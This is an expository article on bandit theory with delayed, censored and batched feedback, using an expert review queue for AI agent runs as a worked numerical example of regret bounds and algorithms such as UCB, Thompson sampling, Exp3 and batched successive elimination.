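# Delayed and long-horizon feedback in bandit models of expert review

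## How waiting for an expert's verdict becomes a bandit problem

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A single run can last for hours and produce code or a research memo that only an expert can judge. While the expert reviews it, whoever commissions the work has to keep choosing which agent gets the next task. They may make dozens or thousands of these choices by guesswork before the first verdict comes back. Bandit theory, a branch of statistics and machine learning, studies repeated choices like these, and part of it deals with delayed feedback. A neighbouring field, active learning, studies which items an expert should review.

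### Arms, rounds and regret

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, which are nicknamed "one-armed bandits." A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and can find out what each one pays only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard model. A learner (a person or a program) has K options, called arms, and T rounds in which to choose. In each round, the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward.

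The running example here, an expert review queue, is a bandit of this kind. A team can request runs from four sources, each an agent with its own model, instructions and tools. Every day it sends 20 runs to experts, who pass or fail each one. A verdict takes 10 working days, and the project lasts 100. Experts pass half the runs from the best source and 40 percent of those from each of the other three, but the team doesn't know these rates or which source is best. All these figures are assumed, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Measured review times come later.

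| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of agent runs (arms) | K | 4 |
| Runs sent to experts (rounds) | T | 2,000 |
| Pass rate, best source | | 0.5 |
| Pass rate, each other source | | 0.4 |
| Gap between best source and the others | Δ | 0.1 |
| Delay between a choice and its verdict | d | 10 working days, about 200 rounds |
| Outstanding verdicts once the queue is full | σ | 200 |

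Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Formally, it is T times the best arm's mean reward, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the learner chose. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) use an equivalent form that is easier to work with, the sum over all arms of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner picks it. In the queue, each run from a weaker source adds a tenth of a pass to the regret. A team that used the best source throughout would expect 1,000 passes. An even split among the four sources would yield 850, a regret of 150, and a team that never used the best source would have a regret of 200, the maximum possible.

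A pass counts the same whether the verdict takes a day or a fortnight, so delay does harm only through the choices the team makes while waiting. No verdict comes back during the first ten days of the project, and the team makes 200 choices without any feedback. If each source is equally likely to be the best one, those choices lose 15 passes on average, whatever the method. The verdicts on the last 200 runs arrive after the project has closed, too late to inform any choice.

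The example has stochastic rewards: each source has a fixed pass rate, and each run is an independent draw from it. Adversarial rewards may instead follow any sequence fixed in advance. Regret is then the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the single best arm over the whole sequence. Ordinary changes can break the assumption of fixed rates, such as a supplier swapping a source's underlying model on day 40 or a panel of experts gradually raising its standards. The stochastic model allows much stronger guarantees but covers less of what can go wrong. The amount of regret that delay adds also differs between the two models.

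### Exploration and exploitation

A greedy learner, which always picks the arm with the best record so far, can miss the best arm. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* with three arms whose success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the learner starts by expecting 0.5 from each, tries the worst arm twice and succeeds both times. That arm now looks better than the other two, so the learner picks it again. Its estimated success rate settles towards 0.7 while the estimates for the untried arms stay at 0.5, so the learner never tries the 0.9 arm. To avoid this, the learner has to spend some rounds on exploration, choosing arms for what they reveal, and the rest on exploitation, choosing the arm that looks best. Unlike in ordinary statistics, where the data are given, a bandit learner's choices determine which data it receives. *Foundations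 of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the whole difficulty to this.

Three rules for balancing exploration and exploitation recur throughout the literature. One of them, successive elimination, tries all the arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. When the top of one arm's interval falls below the bottom of another's, the learner permanently drops the lower arm. In Slivkins's version, the interval extends √(2 log T / n) on either side of the average, where n is the number of rewards seen from that arm.

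Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules use the same intervals differently, by having the learner pick the arm with the highest upper end in each round. An arm's upper end can be high because the arm has done well or because it has had few trials, and either is a decent reason to try it. People call this optimism under uncertainty.

Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method. For pass-or-fail rewards, the learner keeps a beta distribution for each arm, a curve over its possible success rates, and updates it by adding one to a count of successes or failures. In each round it draws one plausible success rate from every arm's curve and picks the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one. Russo and colleagues give a case in which two arms have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two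 successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It rarely if ever picks the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, but keeps testing the third because little is known about it. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) reports that Thompson sampling outperformed several UCB rules in simulations.

Even with immediate verdicts, these rules can behave very differently at the scale of the review queue. With T at 2,000 and a gap of 0.1, the textbook intervals separate only after about 6,000 verdicts on each source. The project has 2,000 runs in all, so successive elimination would almost certainly never drop a source and would lose the same 150 passes as an even split. UCB with the same intervals favours the leading source long before the evidence is conclusive. By a rough calculation, it would send a little over half the runs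 to the best source and lose around 95 passes. Practitioners would use tighter intervals, but a gap of ten percentage points is still hard to detect in a few hundred pass-or-fail verdicts.

The simplest way to run UCB with delayed feedback, which Joulani and colleagues analyse, is to compute the intervals from the rewards that have arrived. Those intervals barely change between arrivals, so if verdicts come in once a day, UCB sends all 20 of that day's runs to one source. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each run, so it spreads its choices even when no new verdicts have arrived.

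### Choosing a source and choosing what to label

So far the problem has been to find which source, or which policy for running agents, produces the best work. A second problem is to choose which finished runs an expert should label when there are too few experts to label them all. The two are easy to confuse because both involve sending work to experts and learning from their answers, but they have different measures of loss and different theories.

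Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, distinguishes bandit theory, which handles the choice of source, from active learning, which handles the choice of what to label. Bandit theory measures loss as regret. Active learning aims to produce a classifier, a function that predicts the expert's verdict from the run itself, and measures loss as excess error, which is the classifier's error rate minus that of the best classifier in the class under consideration. An excess error of 0.03 means three more wrong predictions per hundred runs than the best classifier would make. Active learning also counts the number of labels used. A failed run counts as a loss in a bandit problem, but its label may be the most useful one an active learner gets that week.

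Zhu's standard example of what active learning can gain is a single cut-off, where every run under some unknown length passes and every longer one fails. Labelling runs at random takes on the order of 1/ε labels to get the error down to ε. A learner that picks its labels can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one percent, that is roughly 100 labels with random labelling and 7 when the learner picks. The same principle applies to richer classifiers. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes a problem as easy when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of examples, because the learner can request labels only for those. Savings as large as in the cut-off example are rare. Zhu finds them mostly with simple classifiers and little noise, and we can't assume either for expert verdicts on long work.

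Halving also depends on seeing each answer before asking the next question. With a ten-day wait, seven labels requested in sequence take 70 working days, while a hundred random labels requested at 20 a day all arrive in about 15. Active learning still saves expert hours, but it takes much longer. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies labelling when labels arrive late or not at all, and measures the loss as excess risk, another term for excess error.

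A team may well face both problems at once. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), an algorithm first picks a language model to answer each prompt. Once a model has answered a set number of prompts, the algorithm requests feedback on one of that model's past answers, chosen to add the most information about the model. Such combinations matter because the two aims conflict. A team that keeps regret low gets labels mostly from its favourite source, so a classifier trained on them has few examples from the other three.

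A third objective is best-arm identification, in which only the final recommendation counts. It fits a trial period in which nobody uses the runs. The team does use the runs in the review queue, so regret is the right measure.

### Why the wait counts in rounds

Bandit theory measures delay by the number of decisions made before a verdict arrives, so a wait in days matters only through the number of decisions made per day. With a ten-day wait, 10 verdicts are outstanding at one run a day and 10,000 at a thousand runs a day.

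With about 250 verdicts on each source, the best source in the example ranks first more than nine times in ten. At one run a day, collecting those thousand verdicts takes a thousand working days, so waiting ten more makes little difference. At a thousand runs a day, the first day's work contains enough evidence, but the verdicts take ten days to arrive, and by then the team has made another 9,000 choices without them. The review queue, at 20 a day, is affected by both the scarcity of verdicts and the delay. Its first ten days produce 50 verdicts per source, and with 50 the best source ranks first only about two times in three.

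*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies the fast end of this range at the streaming service Spotify, which can make a huge number of recommendations during even a brief wait. Its model groups users into daily batches so that the number of decisions per day can vary separately from the number of days until an outcome. This separation is useful because more decisions per day eventually give a learner more data but don't make the first outcome arrive sooner.

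### Four ways for a verdict to be missing

In the simplest case, every verdict is sure to arrive after some number of rounds, labeled with the decision it belongs to, though verdicts may arrive out of order. If the delay is always ten days, for example, the learner works from information that is ten days old, and each day it receives the verdicts on one more day of decisions.

Verdicts may instead come in groups. If a panel met every 20 working days and judged every run awaiting a verdict, the 2,000 runs would fall into five batches of 400. A batch is a group of decisions that the team fixes before using any of their verdicts. No verdicts are outstanding when a new batch begins, but the team has only four chances to change its approach.

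Some verdicts never arrive because an expert leaves or a contested run is set aside until the project ends. A verdict that has not arrived when the observation window closes is censored. If verdicts go missing at random, the learner just has less data, but if the outcome affects which ones go missing, the averages are wrong. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) starts from a verification service that may confirm correct and incorrect predictions at different speeds and leave some outcomes unreported. In the review queue, suppose half the best source's passes went unreported while all its failures were reported. Its visible pass rate would be 0.33, below the 0.4 of its rivals, and more data of the same kind would only make the team more confident that the rivals were better. Regret still counts the unreported passes because the work was good even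 though its verdicts never arrived.

Finally, the learner may receive an early signal, which is an observation that arrives before the final verdict and is related to it, such as a passing test suite or a reviewer's first impression. (The final verdict is the expert judgment that defines the reward, so it cannot be wrong within the model.) Zhang and colleagues call feedback progressive when the outcome becomes steadily more predictable over time, and distinguish this from delayed feedback proper, where the learner observes nothing until the end. Their outcome was a listener's engagement with a podcast over 60 days, and each day's listening revealed part of it.

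*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) models a coding agent whose tasks take from 10 to more than 200 turns. At every turn, a learner can nudge the agent's internal activations in one of K ways. The learner gets a hint before each turn about how well each nudge will do, but after the last turn it gets only one total for the whole task. Standard models of delay don't fit this setting, because they assume that every decision eventually gets its own reward. The review queue doesn't have this problem because the team picks one source for a whole run, so the verdict belongs to that choice alone.

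### What proofs, simulations and data can establish

A proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, and a lower bound can show that no rule will do better. But the upper bounds on regret can be too large to be useful. Slivkins proves two for successive elimination and UCB, one growing as √(KT log T) and the other as log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the weaker arms. In the review queue these come to about 247 and 228 passes, before multiplying by constants that the notation leaves out, while the most anyone can lose is 200. The bounds therefore don't help forecast regret for this project, but they do show how regret changes as the project grows or the gap narrows.

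Simulations can measure how large the difference between two methods is. Russo and colleagues compared greedy choice with Thompson sampling over ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds each. Their results establish how the two methods behave when the options' success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but not whether any real set of options has similar rates.

Field data from recommendation and advertising come from real people and include real delays. Zhang and colleagues ran an A/B test, in which two versions of a system serve different users side by side, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Such a test can show that one version beat the other on that service. It cannot measure regret, because nobody knows what the best possible recommendations would have earned, and clicks or listening hours are very different from an expert's considered opinion. Clinical trials, the original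 application of bandits, are more like expert review because outcomes can take months and every observation is expensive. However, they have far fewer patients than a website has users, so their estimates are less precise.

Measurements of agent runs and their review show how long verdicts take, how often two experts agree, and how early a run's result becomes clear, all of which the theory takes as given. These measurements alone give no reason to prefer one rule over another. They also go out of date quickly, since a new model can suddenly change a source's pass rate.

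## Proofs about what delay costs

The review queue loses 15 passes on average before its first verdict comes back. How many more it loses because of the ten-day wait depends on how well the team uses the verdicts once they start to arrive. Theorists often study this further loss through reductions. They take an algorithm built for immediate feedback, add bookkeeping that hides the delay from it, and work out how much the bookkeeping adds to the loss. Joulani and colleagues gave one reduction for stochastic rewards and another for adversarial rewards, and showed that delay adds far less loss in the stochastic case.

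### A queue of late verdicts

For stochastic rewards, the wrapper keeps a separate queue of verdicts for each arm.

1. The ordinary algorithm names an arm.
2. If that arm's queue holds a verdict, the wrapper passes it to the algorithm, which updates its estimates and names its next arm. This uses up no real round.
3. If the queue is empty, the wrapper plays the arm for real, and keeps playing it in every round until a verdict on that arm comes back.
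4. The wrapper files each returning verdict in the queue of the arm it belongs to.

The algorithm inside the wrapper always gets a verdict on the arm it has just chosen, so it behaves exactly as it would without delay. The verdict usually comes from an earlier run, but when rewards are stochastic, any verdict on that arm is equally informative. This argument holds only if delays are unrelated to outcomes. If failures came back faster than passes, the queues would fill with failures first.

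To find the cost, consider the last time the wrapper plays a particular arm. The arm's queue is empty at that moment, so the inner algorithm has already used every verdict on the arm that has come back. The wrapper has therefore played the arm more often than the inner algorithm asked for it, but only by the number of verdicts still outstanding on that arm. Each extra play costs the arm's gap. The total regret is at most the regret without delay plus, for each worse arm, the gap times the largest number of verdicts ever outstanding on it. With a UCB rule inside the wrapper, and with constants left out, the bound is

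Σ (log T / Δ + σ_max · Δ),

where the sum runs over the worse arms and σ_max is the largest number of verdicts outstanding at any one time.

The second term, which is the regret added by delay, does not contain T. A project ten times as long as the review queue would still have only 200 verdicts outstanding at any time. The learner gets the same evidence as one with no delay, only 200 rounds later. Once that evidence makes clear which source is best, the 200 missing verdicts would hardly ever change the choice, so lacking them adds almost no regret.

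In the review queue, the delay term is 200 times the sum of the three gaps, or 60 passes. A team that followed the reduction exactly could lose that many. UCB starts by trying each source once, so the wrapper would send about 200 runs to the first source before a verdict on it came back, then 200 to the second, and so on. After 800 runs and 40 working days, the team would be 60 passes behind, although some of those runs would have gone to exploration anyway. A team that rotated among the four sources during the first ten days would lose only 15 passes in that time and would have verdicts on all four by day 20. Joulani and colleagues also proved the same delay term for the simpler rule, which computes UCB's intervals from whatever verdicts have arrived and needs much less memory than a set of queues.

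Real reviews don't all take ten days, but irregular delays add little to this bound. If each verdict's delay is an independent random draw with a mean of 200 rounds, a lemma in the same paper bounds the expected maximum number outstanding at about 294 over 2,000 rounds, even if a few delays are enormous. A few lost verdicts add even less. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) gives the extreme case, in which the first verdict takes the whole project and the rest are immediate. The longest delay is then T, but σ_max is 1. If 20 runs in the review queue got stuck until the end, σ_max would rise from 200 to at most 220 and the delay term from 60 to 66.

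### Copies taking turns

The queues fail when rewards are adversarial, because a source's verdict from day 1 can't replace its verdict on day 40 if the supplier may have changed the model in between. For this case, Joulani and colleagues extended a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich devised in 2002 for learners that see every arm's reward. The wrapper runs several copies of the ordinary algorithm. After a copy makes a choice, the wrapper doesn't use it again until the verdict on that choice arrives. In each round, the wrapper uses a copy that isn't waiting for a verdict, and starts a new one only if all the existing copies are waiting.

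Suppose the ordinary algorithm's regret over n rounds without delay is never more than f(n), where f is a concave function, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. If every delay is d rounds, the proof goes like this:

- The wrapper needs d + 1 copies. The first acts in rounds 1, d + 2, 2d + 3 and so on, and its previous verdict has always arrived by its next turn.
- Each copy therefore faces a problem with no delay that lasts T/(d + 1) rounds, and its regret on those rounds is at most f(T/(d + 1)).
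- The total regret is no greater than the sum of the copies' regrets. The total compares the learner with one arm for the whole project, while each copy's regret compares it with the best arm for that copy's own rounds, which is at least as hard to match.
- Adding up the copies gives a total of at most (d + 1) · f(T/(d + 1)).

When delays vary, the number of copies is σ_max + 1, and some copies act more often than others. Because f is concave, an even split of the rounds is the worst case, so the bound still holds with σ_max in place of d.

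The best algorithms for adversarial bandits have an f(n) of about √(Kn). Substituting this gives √((d + 1)KT), which is √(d + 1) times the regret without delay. In the review queue, the rate rises from 89 passes to about 1,270. The method is wasteful because each copy learns only from its own verdicts. With a delay of 200, there would be 201 copies, each choosing about ten runs in the entire project, and ten pass-or-fail verdicts are too few to learn much about four sources.

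Joulani and colleagues concluded that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones. They had no lower bounds to prove this for bandits.

### From a multiplied penalty to an added one

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) proved in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* that with K arms and a fixed delay of d rounds, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows as √((K + d)T), up to logarithmic factors. The bound adds the number of arms and the delay under the square root, whereas running separate copies of a bandit algorithm multiplies them.

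This result uses Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm and picks arms with probabilities proportional to their weights. When an arm does badly, Exp3 lowers its weight, and lowers it more if the arm was unlikely to be picked, to compensate for having fewer results from that arm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues changed only the timing, so that a single copy of Exp3 updates whenever a verdict arrives, however old it is.

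Their proof shows that old verdicts are still useful because Exp3's choice probabilities change slowly. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is small enough, the probability of picking any given arm grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/d per round. Over a delay of d rounds, it grows by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. When a verdict arrives, the learner is therefore still choosing in roughly the same way as when it made the decision. Most of the later proofs also depend on limiting this change.

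The remaining delay penalty is unavoidable, as an example from the review queue shows. Suppose the project is divided into ten blocks of 200 runs, and in each block a coin toss for each source decides whether all its runs pass or all fail. No verdict on a block arrives before the block is over, so no method can do better than guessing, and every team expects 1,000 passes. In hindsight, the luckiest of the four sources will on average have had 6.6 good blocks out of ten, or about 1,320 passes. The expected regret is therefore about 320 whatever the team does. With immediate verdicts, the team could avoid this loss by trying sources in each block until one passed, then staying with it for the rest of the block. In general, blocks of length d reduce T rounds to T/d rounds that each count d times, which gives a penalty of order √(dT log K).

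Delays that differ from one verdict to the next took a few more years. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, replaced dT with D, the sum of all the delays, but their algorithm had to know either T and D beforehand or each delay at the time of the decision. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, removed both requirements and proved a rate of

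√(KT) + √(D log K).

The first term is the ordinary regret from seeing only the chosen arm's reward, and the second is the regret from acting on old information. Copies taking turns incur the first kind of regret once per copy. Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm chooses its probabilities by weighing the estimated past losses against a penalty for favouring any arm too strongly. The penalty has one part for each kind of regret. The part for delay depends on a running total of the verdicts outstanding in each round, which the learner can count. A verdict that takes 200 rounds adds 200 to this total, so by the end of the project the total equals D.

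In the review queue, D is about 400,000. Zimmert and Seldin's rate comes to 89 plus 745, or about 830 passes, compared with 1,270 for the copies. The gap is much larger with more arms. With a hundred sources, Zimmert and Seldin's rate would be about 1,800 and the copies' about 6,340.

Their algorithm has no closed formula for its probabilities, so a program must solve a small optimisation problem each round. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) shows that plain Exp3 comes within a logarithmic factor of the same rate. With four sources, this factor raises the 89 to about 105, a difference few teams would notice.

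### Giving up on very late verdicts

A few extreme delays can inflate D. If the verdicts on the first 89 runs arrived only at the end of the project and all the others arrived immediately, D would be about 174,000 and the delay term about 490. But a learner that ignored those 89 runs would lose at most 89 on them, one per run, and would face no delay on the rest.

Thune and colleagues built this into a wrapper called Skipper, which discards any verdict that takes longer than a set threshold. To choose the threshold well without knowing T and D, their algorithm needs to know each decision's delay when it makes that decision. This is plausible in the settings they mention, which are laboratories that know their processing times and backlogs, and medical images whose annotation depends on the work schedules of medical professionals. A team that can see its experts' calendars is in much the same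 position.

Zimmert and Seldin's version doesn't need such a forecast. It counts a missing verdict as outstanding until the wait exceeds √(D/log K), with the running total in place of D, and then skips it. By the end of the review project, that limit would be about 537 rounds, or 27 working days. The algorithm still learns from a skipped verdict if it eventually arrives, but the continued wait no longer makes its updates more cautious. Masoudian and colleagues later proved a lower bound that matches the rate with skipping. Skipping doesn't help the current review queue, because every verdict takes ten days and none is late enough to be worth skipping.

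### Why the numbers differ so much

| Quantity in the review queue | Formula, constants omitted | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial rate without delay | √(KT) | 89 |
| Adversarial rate, copies taking turns | √((d + 1)KT) | 1,270 |
| Later adversarial rate | √(KT) + √(D log K) | 830 |
| Stochastic delay term | σ_max × sum of the gaps | 60 |
| Choosing uniformly for the first 200 runs | 200 × average gap of the four sources | 15 |

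The figure of 15 is the exact loss for one stretch of the project with known pass rates. The figure of 60 is higher because the proof adds a loss for 200 outstanding verdicts from each of the three weaker sources, although the team never has more than 200 outstanding in total.

Most of the jump from 60 to 830 arises because an adversarial bound has to cover a wider range of situations. The gap between two sources can be as large as 1, ten times the gap in the example, and the best source can keep changing. Old information can therefore hurt a team throughout the project, whereas with fixed pass rates it hurts mainly at the start. Doubling the project to 4,000 runs would leave the stochastic delay term at 60 but raise the adversarial one from 745 to about 1,050. Part of the 830 is also slack in the bound, since the loss in the coin-toss world, which is about as bad as a delay of this length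 allows, is 320.

The figures 830 and 1,270 cover the same reward sequences, and the second is higher only because it comes from a worse method.

Whether the stochastic or the adversarial bound applies to a real review queue depends on how steady the sources are. The stochastic bound doesn't cover even a single model swap. The adversarial bound does, but it is probably far too pessimistic for that case, because one swap is a much smaller change than tossing a coin for every source every ten days.

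### Algorithms that don't need to know which case holds

A team usually can't tell in advance whether pass rates will hold steady. Successive elimination can lose passes for the rest of the project if it permanently drops a source that later improves, while an adversarial algorithm explores more than it needs to if nothing changes. Algorithms with good guarantees whether or not pass rates change are called best-of-both-worlds algorithms.

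Masoudian and colleagues retuned Zimmert and Seldin's method to get the first algorithm for delayed feedback with both adversarial and stochastic guarantees. The longest delay must be known in advance. The adversarial guarantee is nearly as good as the original's, but the stochastic guarantee is weak when gaps are small, because the main delay term for each worse arm is σ_max/(Δ log K), compared with σ_max Δ for the queue reduction. In the review queue, the delay terms add up to about 4,800 passes in a project of 2,000 runs.

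Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues closed most of this gap with a different design in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025). Their algorithm starts as successive elimination, but it keeps sending a few runs to every source it has eliminated. It repeatedly halves an eliminated source's share of runs while the source keeps doing badly, and doubles that share if the source does much better than expected from its record. After 3 log T doublings, about 23 in the review queue, it treats the rewards as non-stochastic and switches permanently to an adversarial algorithm.

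The delay term in the stochastic case is now σ_max times the average gap over all the arms, apart from a factor of log K. In the review queue this term is 15, the same as the regret from choosing uniformly for the first 200 runs. It is lower than the queue reduction's 60 because the algorithm plays all the remaining sources equally often, which spreads the outstanding verdicts among them. Lancewicki and colleagues had proved in 2021 that no algorithm can improve on this rate when delays are constant. So for stochastic rewards with a handful of arms, delay adds only a small amount of regret, and theorists know that amount almost exactly.

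### Linear, continuous and pairwise choices

Four unrelated sources are the simplest case. A team might instead build 40 sources by combining five models, four prompts and two sets of tools, and expect a verdict on one combination to be evidence about the others that share its parts. This is a linear bandit, in which each arm has n features (here 11) and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. In *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) proved that delay still only adds a term to regret. That term is the mean delay of the slowest arm if delays are random, or about σ_max if they are arbitrary. The best previous result multiplied the mean delay by n^(3/2), which is about 36 for 11 features.

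The proof allows some arms to be slower than others but requires each delay to be independent of the verdict. Without that independence, the delay term grows by a factor of √n, and no algorithm can avoid this. Another form of the bound uses the median delay instead of the mean, which increases the main term by a factor of √2. The slowest half of the verdicts could then take any length of time without making the guarantee worse.

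The choice can also be continuous, such as a time limit between one and ten hours for each run. Lipschitz bandits assume that similar settings earn similar rewards. Liu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, allowed any sequence of delays fixed in advance and found an added penalty of about √D for both stochastic and adversarial rewards. In the adversarial case, the learner must know D beforehand. For the review queue's delays, √D is about 630. This penalty keeps growing with the project even when rewards are stochastic, unlike the delay term for a few separate arms.

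*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) reaches the same √D penalty for another continuous problem, in which the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the setting. It splits regret into the part that would exist without delay and the part caused by the learner's choices drifting while it waits for feedback. An algorithm that is penalized for changing its choices can handle both parts. In one version of the result, the learner sees the loss at two settings in every round, which for a review team would mean having two runs of each task judged.

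Experts often find it easier to say which of two memos is better than to grade either one. Dueling bandits learn from such comparisons. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes random delays and a cutoff after which a comparison counts as missing. The learner must know the probability that a comparison arrives before the cutoff, and it gives extra weight to those that arrive to make up for those that don't. For linear rewards, delay multiplies the regret bound, which is proportional to the number of rounds before the cutoff divided by the arrival probability. With a cutoff of 300 rounds and nine in ten comparisons arriving, that is a factor of 333. This doesn't show that delay is worse for comparisons than for grades, because an upper bound can't rule out a better algorithm. Bounds for ordinary adversarial bandits also had a multiplied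 penalty until later work removed it.

A panel raises another difficulty because its members may report on different days. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models several users who judge each decision, with a separate delay for each user. Its main regret bound grows in proportion to the number of users and to the square root of the longest delay. The learner must know this delay in advance.

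### Constants and the definition of a pass

All the rates above leave out constants, but for a project the size of the review queue, the constants matter more than anything else in the formulas. Zimmert and Seldin's full bound is 4√(KT) + √(8D log K), or about 2,460 passes, which is more than the project's 2,000 runs and so puts no useful limit on the loss. The full bound for UCB with delayed verdicts is about 1,885, of which delay accounts for 60, but the team can lose at most 200 in the stochastic example. That bound drops below the largest possible loss only at around 25,000 runs, which would take about five years at 20 a day.

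Large constants can disable part of an algorithm as well as weaken its guarantee. The 2025 algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues has an additional test for non-stochastic rewards that compares estimated regret so far with a limit. For the review queue, that limit is about 70,000 passes, so the test could never trigger. Using the algorithm at this scale would require smaller constants, and the proof would no longer apply. The rates can still be used to rule out poor designs, such as running 201 copies that share nothing, but not to determine which of two sensible methods would do better over 100 days.

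The proofs also assume that an expert eventually judges every run, however many are waiting, and that the verdict measures exactly what the team wants to maximise. Suppose the highest-rated source leads because its memos are well written and the experts miss their errors. An algorithm with low regret would find that source quickly and send it most of the work, and every bound would still hold.

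## Proofs about learning in a few batches

The algorithms described so far update their choices whenever a verdict arrives. A review team may prefer to keep one plan for several weeks and wait for all the verdicts before setting the next, perhaps because every change takes a meeting or because the experts report as a panel. If pass rates stay constant, a team that changes its plan two or three times can do almost as well as one that reconsiders it after every verdict.

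### Fixed and adaptive batches

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, divide the T rounds into M batches that end at rounds t₁, t₂, …, t_M = T. This list of end points is called the grid. With M = 1 the learner sees no rewards until the last round is over, and with M = T it faces the ordinary bandit problem. Perchet and colleagues analyzed the case of two arms, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the results to any number of arms.

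The learner may have to fix the end of every batch before the first round, which is called a fixed grid, or it may choose the end of each batch when that batch begins, using the rewards seen so far, which is called an adaptive grid. A team has a fixed grid if it books expert panels for days 20, 50 and 90 at the outset, and an adaptive one if it decides after each panel when the next should meet. The best adaptive grid can't do worse than the best fixed one, because the team can ignore what it has seen when it sets the dates.

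Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits*, point out that batching differs from the delays of the previous section because a learner that sets its own batch sizes also sets its own delays. In a batch of 400, the reward for the first choice arrives 399 rounds later, while the reward for the last arrives immediately. Nobody chose the ten-day wait in the review queue, so it is simplest to assume at first that verdicts arrive as soon as a batch ends, and to add the wait afterwards.

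### Batched successive elimination

Gao and colleagues adapted successive elimination to batches:

1. All K sources start in play.
2. During a batch, the team sends the same number of runs to each source still in play.
3. When the verdicts are in, it computes each source's pass rate over all its runs so far.
4. It drops any source that trails the leader by at least √(γ log(TK) / n), where n is the number of verdicts on each surviving source and γ sets how cautious the rule is. This is the same as dropping a source when its confidence interval falls below the leader's.
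5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until only the last batch remains, then sends every run in that batch to the source with the highest pass rate.

In the last step, which Perchet and colleagues call "going for broke," the algorithm does not use the confidence intervals, because nothing learned in the final batch can inform a later choice.

The proof requires γ to be at least 12, though Gao and colleagues used 1 in their simulations. As with ordinary successive elimination, the review queue is too short for the rule to drop many sources. Even with γ = 1, the margin in step 4 shrinks to the gap of 0.1 only after about 900 verdicts on each source, so most of the selection happens at the final commitment.

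### Where to put the boundaries

A good grid makes every batch equally costly in the worst case, since the most expensive batch determines the bound. *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) states the same rule for a harder problem, in which the best arm depends on the features of each case. For K separate arms, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the batch sizes follow in a few steps:

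- By the end of batch m − 1, each surviving source has at least t_{m−1}/K verdicts, enough to expose a gap of about √(K/t_{m−1}).
- A weaker source that is still in play therefore has a gap no larger than that. Using such sources until the end of batch m loses at most t_m · √(K/t_{m−1}).
- The first batch has no earlier verdicts to rely on. It can lose t₁ times the largest possible gap, which Gao and colleagues allow to be √K.
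- Setting each of these losses equal to √K · a gives t₁ = a and t_m = a√t_{m−1}.
- Repeated substitution gives t_m = a^(2−2^(1−m)). The last batch has to end at T, so a = T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))).

The regret is therefore about

√K · T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))),

up to logarithmic factors. This is a minimax rate, meaning that it covers the worst gap the learner could face. Gao and colleagues proved that no algorithm with a fixed grid can beat it by more than logarithmic factors.

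| Batches | Batches end at run | Rate for the review queue (passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159, 2,000 | 317 |
| 3 | 77, 675, 2,000 | 154 |
| 4 | 58, 437, 1,205, 2,000 | 115 |
| 5 | 51, 359, 958, 1,565, 2,000 | 101 |
| 2,000 | every run | 89 |

These figures are useful only for comparing rows. The queue can't lose more than 200 passes, and including the upper bound's logarithmic factors would multiply each batched figure by about four.

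The rate falls quickly because the exponent exceeds 1/2, its value with full adaptivity, by 1/(2(2^M − 1)), and each extra batch more than halves this gap. Once 2^M reaches log T, the rate is less than twice its fully adaptive value, so about log log T batches are enough (with the outer logarithm in base 2). That is three batches for 2,000 runs, four for a million and five for a trillion.

Equal batches do much worse. With a panel every 20 working days, the team splits the first 400 runs equally among the sources, even if one is far better than the rest, while the five-batch grid in the table would allow a first check after 51 runs. Perchet and colleagues showed that, for a given gap, the extra regret from equal batches can grow in proportion to T/M, so with a fixed number of panels it can grow in proportion to the length of the project.

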